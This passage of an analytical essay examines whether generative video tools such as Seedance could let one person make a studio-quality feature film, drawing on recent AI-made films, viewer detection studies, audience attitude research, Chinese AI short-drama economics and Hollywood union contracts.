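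Seedance generates speech, music and sound effects with the pictures, which saves work on a single clip. But a film needs a voice that stays the same for two hours and music that continues across cuts, so somebody still has to build the soundtrack. Somebody also has to choose the shots. At the *Hell Grind* rate, a two-hour film would produce 324 hours of footage, which would take eight working weeks to watch once.

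### What newer models have changed

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on July 31, less than six months after Robinson's post. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model generates up to 30 seconds of video at once, and users can extend the result several times while keeping the same characters and setting. They can attach up to 30 images, ten videos and ten audio clips, roughly three times as many as before. They can also change part of a clip by specifying when the change should happen.

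These improvements target the right problems. More reference pictures should help a character stay recognisable, and local editing lets a filmmaker fix one bad second of a 30-second clip without discarding the other 29. But ByteDance promises videos "lasting several minutes", which is still far shorter than a two-hour film.

Users disagreed about how much the new model helped. TMTPost reports that some traditional filmmakers praised its lighting and control of space, while people who made short dramas found it slow and expensive. Cao's team went back to Seedance 2.0, which had filled in whatever a vague prompt left out. The new model followed instructions more literally, so a user who couldn't describe camera positions and lighting might get a worse result. Cao's company docked the pay of staff who wasted generations, which gave them little reason to experiment. A small contractor in Zhengzhou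 used Seedance 2.5 for the shots that would impress a client and cheaper models for the rest.

This partly supports Reese's forecast. A model that follows precise instructions suits a trained director working alone, which is what he expected his "Christopher Nolan" to be, but it is less useful to someone who types a two-line prompt.

Other companies have kept pace. Kuaishou, a Chinese rival, released Kling 4.0 in October with 30-second clips and 4K output. In February, Geo.tv (2026) had reported that some studios and technologists thought AI could not yet produce true 4K films of cinema quality. Resolution is therefore no longer the obstacle, though faces can still move unnaturally in 4K.

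The lead in public rankings changes every few months. Parisi (2025) reported in *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* that Runway's Gen-4.5 took first place among silent text-to-video models in December 2025. On Arena in April, Alibaba's new HappyHorse-1.0 came within 16 points of Seedance 2.0, much closer than Veo 3.1 had. With a gap that small, voters would prefer Seedance only about 52% of the time. On another ranking site, Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse was ahead in three of four categories.

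By August, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 were within nine points of each other in Artificial Analysis's rankings. So the forecast doesn't depend on ByteDance's Seedance. If the studios' lawyers shut it down, a filmmaker could switch to a similar model. However, the votes are on single short clips, and a model could win most of them and still be very bad at keeping a character consistent for an hour.

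### Films by one person or a small team

*Odysseus: The Fall*, a two-and-a-half-hour version of Homer's *Odyssey*, comes closest to what Reese described. Ash Koosha wrote and directed it, composed its score and used his own face for the hero. gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026) reports that he handled the production almost entirely himself. As a co-founder of the AI film studio Fountain 0, he had more support than an amateur working at home, but the film is easily long enough and is close to being one person's work.

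The film did not pass for a Hollywood production. gen-ai.news describes sharp criticism and a result well short of basic cinematic standards. It came out after Christopher Nolan's *Odyssey*, so viewers could compare it with a recent studio version. Reese had named Nolan as the sort of talent who would do wonders with these tools, and within months someone else had used them to film the same story as Nolan.

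Koosha's first film, *Dreams of Violets*, had a warmer reception in places. It is a drama about the protests in Iran and runs for about 75 minutes. He and his brother Pooya made it in two months for less than $2,000, according to Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*. The company announced it as the first live-action feature generated completely by AI to get into a major film festival.

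The $2,000 budget is startlingly low. At $0.30 per second, it buys 111 minutes of video, only one and a half times the length of the film. Either the brothers kept most of what they generated, or they paid much less than Higgsfield's customers. The budget presumably excludes their combined four months of labour.

In a review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets* page, Owen Gleiberman of *Variety* called the film "mostly a bust" as a movie but "something more" as an AI showreel. TheWrap's critic was more interested in why the brothers had made it than in how. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers and to the Iranians whose deaths it dramatises. If the film is a good showreel, that supports the visual half of Reese's forecast, even if it is a bad movie. But a showreel impresses people who know that AI made it, and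 nobody seems to have mistaken *Dreams of Violets* for footage from a camera crew.

A Chinese artist who works as Xuanjiu has had a popular success, though with a phone series rather than a film. He was the sole core creator of *Guixu*, a fantasy told in short episodes. TMTPost reports that nearly three million users of the Hongguo app saved it. He had worked in game art and advertising for more than ten years. Visual faults are less noticeable on a phone, so *Guixu* is better evidence that one person can finish something popular than that the result would look good enough on a cinema screen.

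Larger teams have made more polished films, such as *Hell Grind*, which had 15 directors, cinematographers and editors. Love Horror's *‘Hell Grind’ Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer* reports that, according to Higgsfield, the finished film is 95 minutes long, took 14 days to generate and cost under $500,000, including about $400,000 for computing. The company showed it in May at the Marché du Film, according to *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026). The Marché is a trade market held alongside the Cannes Film Festival, so a screening there doesn't mean the festival selected the film.

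The most ambitious release so far is also the furthest from a one-person production. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction anthology by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles on December 4. Generative AI produced every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). But London said about 31 people worked on the film and the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Human actors performed all the voices. If everyone had worked those hours all year, which is unlikely, the film would have taken more than 90,000 hours.

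London already had a large online following for his AI shorts and knew the tools as well as anyone. To make a film fit for cinemas, he hired enough people to staff a small studio, though he may just have wanted a better film than he could make alone. His producer, Edward Saatchi, has been presenting it to cinemas as animation because it feels more natural in that category. This avoids the comparison Reese had in mind, since audiences don't expect an animated film to look like photographed actors.

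Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, calls London's film the first AI-generated film to get a cinema release in the United States. China had one in October, which opened with 10,000 screenings and sold few tickets, according to gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026). No critics had reviewed London's film by the weekend it opened. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, collected some audience comments, which differed even on how the film looked. One viewer complained of "bad visuals", while another thought the film "looked mostly beautiful" but had a weak story. Camp couldn't confirm that either had attended the premiere.

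The teams that came closest to a studio's polish had 15 or 31 people, and the man who came closest to working alone got the harshest reviews. This roughly fits the discard figures, since fifteen people can reject 63 out of 64 shots in a fortnight, while one person has to accept lower quality or work for years.

### Whether viewers can tell

Several researchers have tested whether people can tell generated video from filmed video. The results support Reese's view more than the film reviews do, but all the tests used short clips.

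Runway ran the largest such test on its own model, Gen-4.5, and published it in January as *The Turing Reel*. In it, 1,043 people each judged whether 20 five-second videos were real or generated. Half were real. To make the others, Runway had the model continue from the first frame of each real video and used the first result every time. People were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 9.5% got at least 15 out of 20, a score about 2% would reach by guessing.

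Runway has an interest in that result, and starting from a real frame helped its model a lot because the frame already contained the person, the room and the light. On the other hand, the company did not pick its best attempts, whereas a filmmaker would. Participants were better at spotting generated clips of people, the subject of most films, than clips of other subjects. They correctly judged 58% to 65% of the clips with faces, hands and human actions, but only 45% to 47% of those with animals or buildings.

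A smaller academic study included scenes meant to look like cinema. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them generated, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. Designers had made several versions of each generated clip and chosen the best. Overall accuracy was 60%. For clips made from text alone with Google's Veo 3, it was 43%, so viewers took them for real more often than not. Accuracy rose to 55% for film scenes, but that figure comes from only two clips. The real clips came from stock and archive footage, so viewers were not comparing Veo with a studio film.

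The most recent experiment used newer models. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, to label silent five-second clips as real or fake. Each clip in the researchers' own collection shows one person speaking, for instance in a studio interview. The volunteers correctly labelled 76% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the generated ones.

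One model did much better than that average. When Lightricks' LTX 2.3 started from a frame of the real video, people called its clips fake 25.2% of the time. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, 24% of the time, so they apparently saw no signs that the LTX clips were fake. A year earlier, viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues had caught 79% of the image-to-video clips, which came from an older Lightricks model. The two studies used different subjects and different viewers, so the drop can't be measured precisely, but it is very large.

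The public rankings were also a poor guide to realism in these results. Of the seven models that Shykula and colleagues tested, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest score at Artificial Analysis, yet people identified 76.5% of its clips as fake. They identified only 42.7% of the clips made from text by HunyuanVideo 1.5, which had the lowest score. Voters on ranking sites may prefer a glossy picture, and gloss can make a clip easier to recognize as fake.

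A film gives viewers many more chances to notice something wrong than a short clip does, so the "indistinguishable" part of the forecast may not have come true yet. Suppose each 15-second stretch has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that reveals the film is AI-made. If those chances are independent, a two-hour film, which has 480 such stretches, has less than a 1% chance of containing no such mistake. For an even chance, the filmmaker would have to reduce the risk to about one in 700 per stretch. Viewers can also compare scenes and may notice that a kitchen has a window it lacked earlier, which a five-second test can't detect.

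Cinema audiences are more forgiving in another way. They haven't been asked to spot fakes, and they often put up with bad effects in studio films. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of showing people ten minutes of an AI film and ten minutes of a mid-budget studio film, with sound, and asking which is which.

### How soon

Nick Schager, who wrote The Daily Beast's article on the clip, shared Reese's forecast. He argued that a short film like Robinson's "wasn't achievable even a year ago", so AI had reached a turning point or was about to. He added that the technology is only as good as the person using it, and that legal trouble would put many people off making films with digital stars. Ten months later, his timeline of "mere years (if not months)" looks wrong about the months but could still prove right about the years.

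Joe Russo's old prediction about an AI Tom Cruise is less similar to Reese's than it sounds, because Russo was describing the end of film as a form. In an interview quoted by The A.V. Club, he said "Filmmaking is going to transform into some other medium", though he didn't know what it would be. Reese expected people to keep watching ordinary movies made in a new way. Russo could be right about interactive stars even if Reese is wrong about solo films, and vice versa.

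Others who agreed with Reese had a commercial interest in saying so. The director of *Hell Grind*, who made the film with 14 colleagues, told Creative Bloq that the future is "one person making a whole film". In the week of Robinson's clip, the Dor Brothers, a Berlin production company, announced that it had made a "$200,000,000 AI movie in just one day", according to Geo.tv. Sceptics dismissed this as hype, and the figure can only be a claim about how expensive the video looked.

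The doubters argued mostly from experience. The A.V. Club pointed out that people had got bored with OpenAI's Sora after a week of alarm and gone back to "actual entertainment". RedShark News' *Seedance 2 AI Seriously Spooks Hollywood, Draws Condemnation* was more cautious, saying that Sora 2 hadn't killed Hollywood and Seedance 2 "probably won't either", but it expected an "extinction level event" at some point.

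A run of false alarms is a good reason to distrust the next person who says "it's over" about a particular product, but a weaker reason to doubt the technology, because each alarm was about a better model than the last. Since February, the maximum length of a Seedance clip has doubled, and one man has released a film longer than most of Hollywood's. Continuity between shots has improved more slowly, if Cao's experience is typical. It seems quite possible that by February 2028 one person will have made a film that passes for a studio fantasy full of monsters and computer effects, though a quiet drama that depends on two faces looks harder.

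OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for commercial reasons, though some people have treated the closure as an answer to Reese. The company announced in March that it would discontinue the product, closed the app in April and ended developers' access in September. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, and that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products. Many of the remaining users were making jokes for their friends. The service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, according to the same paper, or more than $2 a day for each remaining user.

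The closure is poor evidence that AI video had stopped improving, because Chinese companies were releasing better models at the same time. It does suggest that video generation is expensive to provide and that some of today's prices may not last. But a filmmaker who spends $20,000 once and hopes to sell the result is a very different customer from someone who wants free clips every day.

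## Whether talent, taste and audiences change the outcome

Reese predicted that AI would replace the budget and the crew, but that a film would still be only as good as its filmmaker. He could be wrong even if the technology arrives on time, because the tools might hold back even gifted filmmakers, or audiences might ignore what those filmmakers make with them.

David Scarpa, who wrote *Napoleon* and *Gladiator II* for Ridley Scott, replied to Reese in the spring in an essay for *The Hollywood Reporter*'s AI issue. The clip had impressed him too, and he accepted that spectacle would soon cost almost nothing to produce, but he wasn't sure that anyone would watch it.

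### Scarpa's reply

Scarpa starts with chess, where human players still draw an audience even though computers can beat them. Human chess could reasonably have seemed finished in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the greatest player up to that time. Magnus Carlsen has since become rich and famous, and Hikaru Nakamura makes a very good living from chess on YouTube. Almost nobody watches games between the programs that could beat them.

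He then imagines Netflix generating a thrilling new tennis match every day between an AI Carlos Alcaraz and an AI Novak Djokovic. He thinks no tennis fan would watch, because Djokovic's appeal is that a real 38-year-old is doing something that looks impossible at that age. Scarpa says the same about the real Tom Cruise, who still does his own stunts at 63.

Films have no winners, so Scarpa needs another argument to extend his point about sport to cinema. He imagines a channel that makes a new Joachim Trier film every day for people who loved Trier's *Sentimental Value*. He thinks they probably wouldn't watch it either, because they want to know what Trier has to say and to talk about it over dinner.

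He also argues that a photorealistic film made at a computer is a kind of animation, and that Pixar didn't put live-action filmmakers out of business. Once anyone can generate a shot that used to cost $250,000, he says, such shots will be as plentiful as air or water and will lose their value, but human drama will remain as "scarce and valuable as ever". Screenwriters Utopia, a website for screenwriters, quoted that line and commented, "lets hope he is right".

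Scarpa concedes that a three-year-old wouldn't care whether AI had made *Teletubbies*, and that plenty of adults just want something on in the background. He thinks children who grow up with AI programmes may also be less fussy later, and he expects AI material to spread upwards from the cheap end of the business. If tastes do shift this way, his argument holds only for a generation or so.

### Where the comparisons break down

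Scarpa's examples count against fully automatic entertainment much more than against Reese's forecast, which was about a person using software to say something. Nobody is behind the chess programs or the tennis channel. Scarpa would ignore the endless Trier channel because Trier isn't making it, and the same reasoning would favor watching a film that Trier made alone at a computer.

A closer comparison would be a grandmaster who plays with a computer's help. Kasparov promoted this format as Advanced Chess and played a match in 1998. It never became nearly as popular as ordinary chess, where using a computer is cheating. That difference in popularity is better evidence for Scarpa than the example he chose. But a chess game tests what a player can do unaided. Films have never done that, and audiences don't think less of Nolan for working with a crew.

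Actors are a harder problem for Reese. He imagines a solo filmmaker who directs without performers, but some viewers come for the performers. Viewers know that a fake Cruise hanging from a plane is in no danger. That matters a great deal for a *Mission: Impossible* film and much less for a fantasy in which most of the characters are monsters.

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, compared himself to Kasparov a year before Scarpa's essay, but to make the opposite point. According to Splice Today's *AI Will Own Hollywood* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT for film ideas in the style of various directors and decided that its ideas were better than most screenwriters'. Both could be right, because Schrader was thinking about the player who loses and Scarpa about the spectators.

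The comparison with animation also has a problem, because cheap AI films could be released by the thousand. Pixar's films take years and cost as much as big live-action ones, so there could never be enough of them to crowd out anything else. The film industry doesn't necessarily accept AI films as animation, either. Inquisitr reports that in November the Academy barred Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* from competing for the animated feature Oscar because Academy rules define animation as a human craft.

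George Miller, the director of *Mad Max: Fury Road*, prefers to compare AI with photography, which changed painting without ending it. *What Jason Blum Just Said About AI Should Terrify Every Actor*, a newsletter article by marsmag, quotes his remarks, which he made in October 2025 before judging an AI film festival. Painting's survival might not have reassured a portrait painter in the 1850s much, though.

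### "Averaging machines"

Heather Anne Campbell, a *Rick and Morty* writer, objected to the films themselves rather than to how audiences would receive them. She told The New York Times that services like Seedance were at best "averaging machines", and argued that nobody makes the greatest art quickly or impersonally. Her social media feeds were full of AI-generated anime, science fiction and superhero battles that week, and she found nothing poignant or even provocative in them.

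A diffusion model produces one sharp, plausible fight scene, whereas the average of a thousand fight scenes would be a grey blur, so "averaging" is wrong if taken literally. But the scene is plausible because it resembles a lot of existing footage, and developers usually tune their models towards pictures that most people like. A user with a vague prompt will therefore tend to get something typical, which is presumably what Campbell meant.

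A gifted director can avoid typical results only by making many decisions, and a two-line prompt contains very few. The makers of *Hell Grind* wrote very long prompts and rejected nearly everything they generated. That way of working is slow and can, in principle, be personal, so Campbell's objection may apply more to lazy use of these tools than to the tools themselves. Her evidence also fits Reese's forecast fairly well, because he expected people without talent to make bad films, and she had been looking at clips by whoever used the software first.

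Seth Rogen was ruder, telling the media company Brut that whenever he sees an Instagram video announcing that Hollywood is cooked, what follows is "the most stupid dog shit I've ever seen in ...". Film Stories' *Seth Rogen takes aim at writers who use AI* reports that he also said writers who use AI to skip the writing process should find another job, since he likes writing and doesn't want a tool that makes him do less of it. Reese would probably agree, but Rogen's enjoyment of writing gives a studio no reason to pay for the slower method.

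### What talented people have made so far

Within a week of the clip, Jia Zhangke released a short film for Chinese New Year made with Seedance 2.0. Jia, who won the top prize at Venice in 2006 with *Still Life*, is a director of about the stature Reese had in mind. The film shows him talking to an AI version of himself, but both men on screen are AI-generated, and Jia didn't act in it.

TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* contrasts Jia's short film with Robinson's clip. Its writer, Carrie Marshall, called the clip impressive slop and compared watching it to watching two computer-generated robots hit each other. She found Jia's film "a lot more human", although parts had the usual unreal sheen and some of the dialogue was stilted. She also recommended the posts of the writer and director Zack Morrison, who had dismissed an AI-generated Spider-Man short as "a screensaver" because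 it had no story.

This is roughly what Reese predicted, since a better filmmaker got a better film out of the same software. But the evidence is only one short and one critic's opinion, and the subject helped, because a film about a man meeting his artificial double can look slightly artificial without seeming flawed. Much of the film's interest also comes from knowing who Jia is, an advantage that the penniless young Nolan imagined in Reese's gatekeeper post would not have. Jia himself wasn't worried that technology would replace film, and pointed out that the camera was once an unsettling invention too.

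Steven Soderbergh, who has an Oscar for directing *Traffic*, was less successful. Critics at Cannes savaged the John Lennon documentary he made with AI, according to Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026), which is openly hostile to AI films. A documentary about a real musician is very different from what Reese described, but the film was badly received even though Soderbergh has as much talent and taste as anyone could reasonably ask for.

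People who have watched many AI shorts by lesser-known filmmakers give mixed reports. Brian Welk, a journalist at IndieWire, watched six hours of them as a juror for the Reply AI Film Festival. According to gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026), he noticed the same visual styles in unrelated films and a lot of dreamlike or surreal imagery, and he thought the storytelling was weaker than the technique. This is roughly what one would expect from Campbell's remark. Surrealism may also hide the software's mistakes, because viewers can't tell whether a distorted object is intentional.

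The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, by contrast, went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how much humanity she saw on the screen, according to the summary of *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible* (Thorbecke, 2026). She and Welk may not disagree much, since a juror has to watch the entries and festivalgoers usually see only those a jury has selected. If most entries are derivative and a few are moving, Reese was right about both kinds of user.

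The tools have also improved since Campbell spoke. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, said this autumn that AI output had been slop until recently, but that something had changed in the previous couple of months. He was about to launch an AI studio, so he had an obvious reason to think so. TechRadar's *We don’t see AI as a replacement for human actors*, which reports his remarks, also mentions *The Gifted*, an AI-generated trailer that won a competition whose prize was $2.5 million towards a full-length version. Much as in Reese's gatekeeper post, someone used AI to get the attention of people with money, and the next step still took a lot of money.

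### Whether people mind when they know

"The consumer does not care if what they're looking at is AI," Jason Blum, the producer of *Get Out* and *Paranormal Activity*, told *Variety* in October 2025, four months before the clip. In the passage that marsmag quotes, he urged Hollywood to adopt AI, ethically and legally, before other people took over its business, but he offered no evidence for his claim about consumers. His last big film, *M3GAN 2.0*, had just done badly, so he may have been thinking about cheaper production.

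Guy Danella, president of film at XYZ Films, was less relaxed. Malay Mail (2025) reports that a team visited him seeking a couple of million dollars for a fully AI-generated 90-minute film, an idea he called "Skynet cinema", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Aron Peterson, who doubted the two-line prompt, also disagrees with Blum about audiences. He thinks they want evidence that somebody made an effort.

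Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with pictures, music and writing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews a series of experiments in which some participants learned that AI had made a painting, while others believed that a person had made the same painting. Those who thought AI had made it liked it less and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable. Experiments with music gave similar results. So Blum was wrong, at least about people who have been told that AI made the work.

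Chen and his co-authors analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, guessed which ones a human had made, and named a favourite. The median participant guessed 60% correctly. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, the researchers found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. The effect was about the same whether a human or an AI had made the picture.

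People with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% among those with the highest opinion. AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures, so random choice would have given 52%, only slightly more than the rate among people who disliked AI art. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

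Scarpa can take some comfort from this, since people apparently expect a human mind behind anything they love. But they only had to believe that a human made the picture, even when that was false. The test favours Reese in one way, because people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, so someone with some skill had already chosen them. The participants were readers of a popular blog who chose to take the test, and they may not resemble a cinema audience.

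It isn't clear whether liking a picture made people think it was human or the other way round. The same researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. Because the ratings came first, people weren't simply favouring poems they had already called human. The AI poems got higher ratings than the human ones.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people stories of about 200 words, presented as human-written, as AI-written, or with no author given. The AI label made no consistent difference to the average ratings. However, people who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even if they believed AI had written it.

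That is the best evidence for Peterson's view, but it could be circular. People who enjoy a story may assume that it took effort, much as people who loved a picture assumed that a human had painted it. A 200-word story also takes about a minute to read. People may be choosier about a film that takes up an evening and requires a ticket.

*What's Behind the Magic?* (2025) comes closer to cinema because its participants watched a live dance performance. It found that, for the version with AI-made visuals, spectators who learned about the AI only after completing the survey rated the visuals' artistic merit higher than those who had known beforehand. Some spectators also found meanings in the visuals that nobody had intended, so viewers seem able to supply a message themselves, though Scarpa thinks they want to know what a person is trying to tell them.

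How much people mind AI-made video may depend on what they do for a living. In *PaperTok* (2026), a study of AI-made short videos that explain scientific research, 36% of ordinary viewers said they trusted the videos less once they knew AI was used, compared with 66.7% of researchers, whose own work such videos present. Trusting a science video is different from enjoying a thriller. But most of the people who argued about Reese's post in public were filmmakers and critics, who may be as unrepresentative of ticket buyers as the researchers were of ordinary viewers.

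### What young audiences say

At least one viewer has spotted generative AI in a cinema without being asked to look for it. Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, describes a 22-year-old from Nashville who saw Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. He realised during an animated segment that he was looking at generative AI, and found it "really off-putting". Roth later admitted using AI in some scenes and received a lot of abuse for it.

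The research firm NRG polled people for the same report. Nearly two-thirds of its Generation Z respondents (roughly in their teens and twenties) considered it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, a Russian summary of the findings. But 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Generation X. They were more tolerant of AI in colour correction and special effects.

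These answers don't fit either Blum's or Scarpa's view very well. Young people do care whether something is AI, but they are slightly more curious about AI than older people are, as Scarpa feared. Their objection to AI characters bears directly on Reese's forecast, because a person who makes a film alone at a computer has to generate the characters. If that objection lasts, the young Nolan he imagines might do better to use animal or robot characters, or to cast a few friends who can act.

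Фильм Про gives no sample size for the poll, and it says that many of the respondents were worried about their own jobs, which may have affected their answers about films. People can also disapprove of something and watch it anyway. In the picture test, nearly half of the participants who were hostile to AI art still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

### What people have watched and paid for

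China has the most experience of AI entertainment as a business, mainly through short dramas for phones. TMTPost's September report *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* puts the cost of an ordinary AI series at 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, or about $7,000 to $11,000. One with real actors often costs 400,000 to 500,000 yuan. When Seedance 2.0 arrived, producers made as many series as they could.

One team made five series for viewers outside China. Several reached 20 to 30 million plays within two weeks, and another passed 40 million, but the team earned less than 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) in total. If the series cost the usual amount to make, the team lost money.

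Everyone else had the same AI software, and it multiplied the number of series without giving viewers more time to watch them. In April and May there were still few AI series on the foreign market, and even mediocre ones could make money. By July so many Chinese teams had moved in that some series earned a dollar or less for every 10,000 plays. In China, only about 2% of short dramas became hits, so a company would need to make about 50 to expect one.

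Scarpa's prediction about free spectacle fits this market well, but his prediction that people wouldn't watch doesn't, even if many of those plays lasted only a few seconds. He could fairly reply that phone dramas belong with the background television he had already excluded.

The figures weaken the hopeful part of Reese's forecast. He imagined a gifted newcomer using AI to get past Hollywood's gatekeepers, but that newcomer would then compete with many others who had done the same. Scarpa also expects AI agents to copy any successful film almost at once, so that an AI Nolan would have to be more distinctive than a director who works with a camera. *Guixu*, the fantasy series made largely by one man, suggests that one person can still stand out, but its creator was already an experienced professional.

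Cinema audiences have been harder to win over. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the Chinese AI feature that opened in October, cost $1.5 million and took in about $180,000, according to Ganglani (2026) in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*. Even if divided among only its 10,000 first-day screenings, that comes to $18 per screening, or three or four tickets. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* adds that the takings didn't cover the cost of the AI computing.

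"We are the first to try it," said an executive at Bona Film Group, which produced the film, in an interview quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026). One viewer wrote that the film had "totally traumatized" them. It is hard to know whether the AI, the story or the marketing put people off, since films made without AI also fail because of their story or marketing.

Lang (2026), in *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*, compares *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, a humble animated film that people had mocked online a few months earlier. The mockery led to almost $10 million in ticket sales, more than fifty times what *Sanxingdui* had made. Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*, mentions an animated hit that cost $200, apparently the same film. Reese assumed that newcomers lacked polish and that AI would give it to them, but *Niu Lai*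 seems to have succeeded without polish.

In the United States, the people selling *Gods Don't Give Gifts* have been acting as if Scarpa were right. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, says he is telling doubtful cinema owners that the film is "human-made, with a narrative that's human-made and a human team". London doesn't want to hide the AI, but he complained to *The Hollywood Reporter* that mentioning it "sucks all the air out of the room". He also told CBS News that he hadn't just clicked a button, an appeal to effort that Peterson would recognise.

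Saatchi is also relying on London's fans. London's work has had more than a billion views online, and Saatchi compares the film's prospects with those of *Iron Lung*, a hit that a YouTuber distributed himself. In both cases the audience already knows the filmmaker. If London's fans turn up, Reese could argue that people will pay to see a film made with AI, while Scarpa could argue that they came for London. The film opens widely on January 22, 2027, and Inquisitr reports that some big chains have agreed to show it.

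All of this concerns films that audiences know or suspect are AI-made, but AI could also be used less visibly, to write the screenplay. Screenwriters Utopia asked how tempting it would be for an executive at somewhere like Netflix to develop ideas quickly with AI instead of hiring a writer. Scarpa's audience might refuse to watch an AI-generated Tom Cruise, but if the studio filmed an AI-written script with real actors, viewers would have no reason to object unless someone told them how it was written.

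## What "over for us" means for jobs, contracts and copyright

Reese's claim that many people in Hollywood will lose their careers depends heavily on what union contracts let studios do and what copyright law lets them own. Both restrain studios much more than they restrain a newcomer with a computer.

Hollywood has been losing jobs, but most of the losses so far seem to have causes other than AI. One much-criticised film with AI-generated settings still employed about 150 crew members.

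### Three ways to lose a career

Studios could use AI in place of people they now employ. This danger underlies Reese's remark to The New York Times about the price of a screenplay, and it exists whether or not his forecast is right.

Outsiders could also take the studios' audience. If the young person with no money in Reese's gatekeeper post makes a film at home and people watch it instead of a studio film, the studios earn less and make fewer films. Even a studio that refused to use AI could lose business this way. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates in *What AI could mean for film and TV production* that distributors would lose $13.2 billion in revenue if open video platforms captured another 5% of American film and television viewing hours. The platforms would gain only $7.5 billion, because they earn less from each hour of viewing.

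The work could also survive with fewer people doing it. Reese's word "decimated" fits this outcome, at least in its old sense of losing one in ten. A film would still have a writer, a designer and a lighting crew, but they would need fewer assistants or fewer weeks, so from outside the change would look much like an ordinary slump.

The future described in the gatekeeper post could be worse for newcomers than it sounds. Many people enter the industry through junior jobs and learn by helping somebody more experienced build a set or prepare a shot. Software that lets a beginner do this work alone also lets experienced people do it without junior help, so a newcomer might make a film that impresses Hollywood and still find that the job she wanted no longer exists.

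Some outsiders have entered Hollywood in ways that created work for others. Fortune (2026) discussed *Backrooms* and *Obsession*, recent films by directors who started on YouTube. Kane Parsons was a teenager when he began posting his *Backrooms* shorts, and the film company A24 later backed a feature that employed a full cast and crew. A newcomer who used AI in place of a cast and crew would create very little work for other people.

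In *This Hollywood Writer Says 'It's Over.' He's Half Right*, the cinematographer Luc Forsyth compares AI video with the internet's effect on photojournalism and YouTube's effect on broadcasting. Photojournalism is the more worrying comparison for film crews. Anyone with a phone can now take and publish news pictures, and people see more of them than ever, but far fewer photographers have a newspaper salary. In 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* laid off all 28 staff photographers and had reporters take pictures on their phones.

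If film goes the same way, Reese will have been right about careers, but wrong if he meant that films themselves were finished. Photographers lost their jobs partly because of phones, but also because newspapers were cutting staff of every kind after their advertisers moved online. Hollywood has a similar problem, since its audience was moving to other kinds of video well before anyone could generate a convincing fight scene with AI.

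### What the writers' contract prevents

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won protections for writers' credits and pay. Under those terms, a studio can't treat an AI program as a writer, require a writer to use one, or pay a screenwriter less because the studio supplied an AI-generated draft.

This addresses part of Reese's worry about price. If a studio generates a draft for a few dollars and hires Reese to fix it, the studio has to pay him as though the draft didn't exist, so it saves nothing on his fee. To save money, it would have to hire no writer, and the 2023 terms don't require a human writer on every film.

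The writers' 2026 agreement runs until May 1, 2030, and keeps the earlier protections. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it adds a requirement that companies tell the guild in writing when they license scripts, or the films and programmes made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This is a fairly modest gain, because a right to discuss a licence is much weaker than a right to refuse one.

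Members approved the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). Health insurance was a bigger concern in the talks than AI. The guild's president, Michele Mulroney, cited "industry contraction" and the soaring cost of healthcare.

Writers at the bottom of the pay scale may not be the most tempting to replace. Under the new agreement, a writer who replaces virtually all of an existing script for a high-budget film must receive at least $57,500 if the contract calls for a "page-one rewrite". That is less than a tenth of 1% of a $70 million budget. Replacing that writer would save the studio very little and risk the rest of the budget on a worse script. Reese presumably charges far more, so he has better grounds than a beginner for worrying about his fee.

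### What the actors' contract prevents

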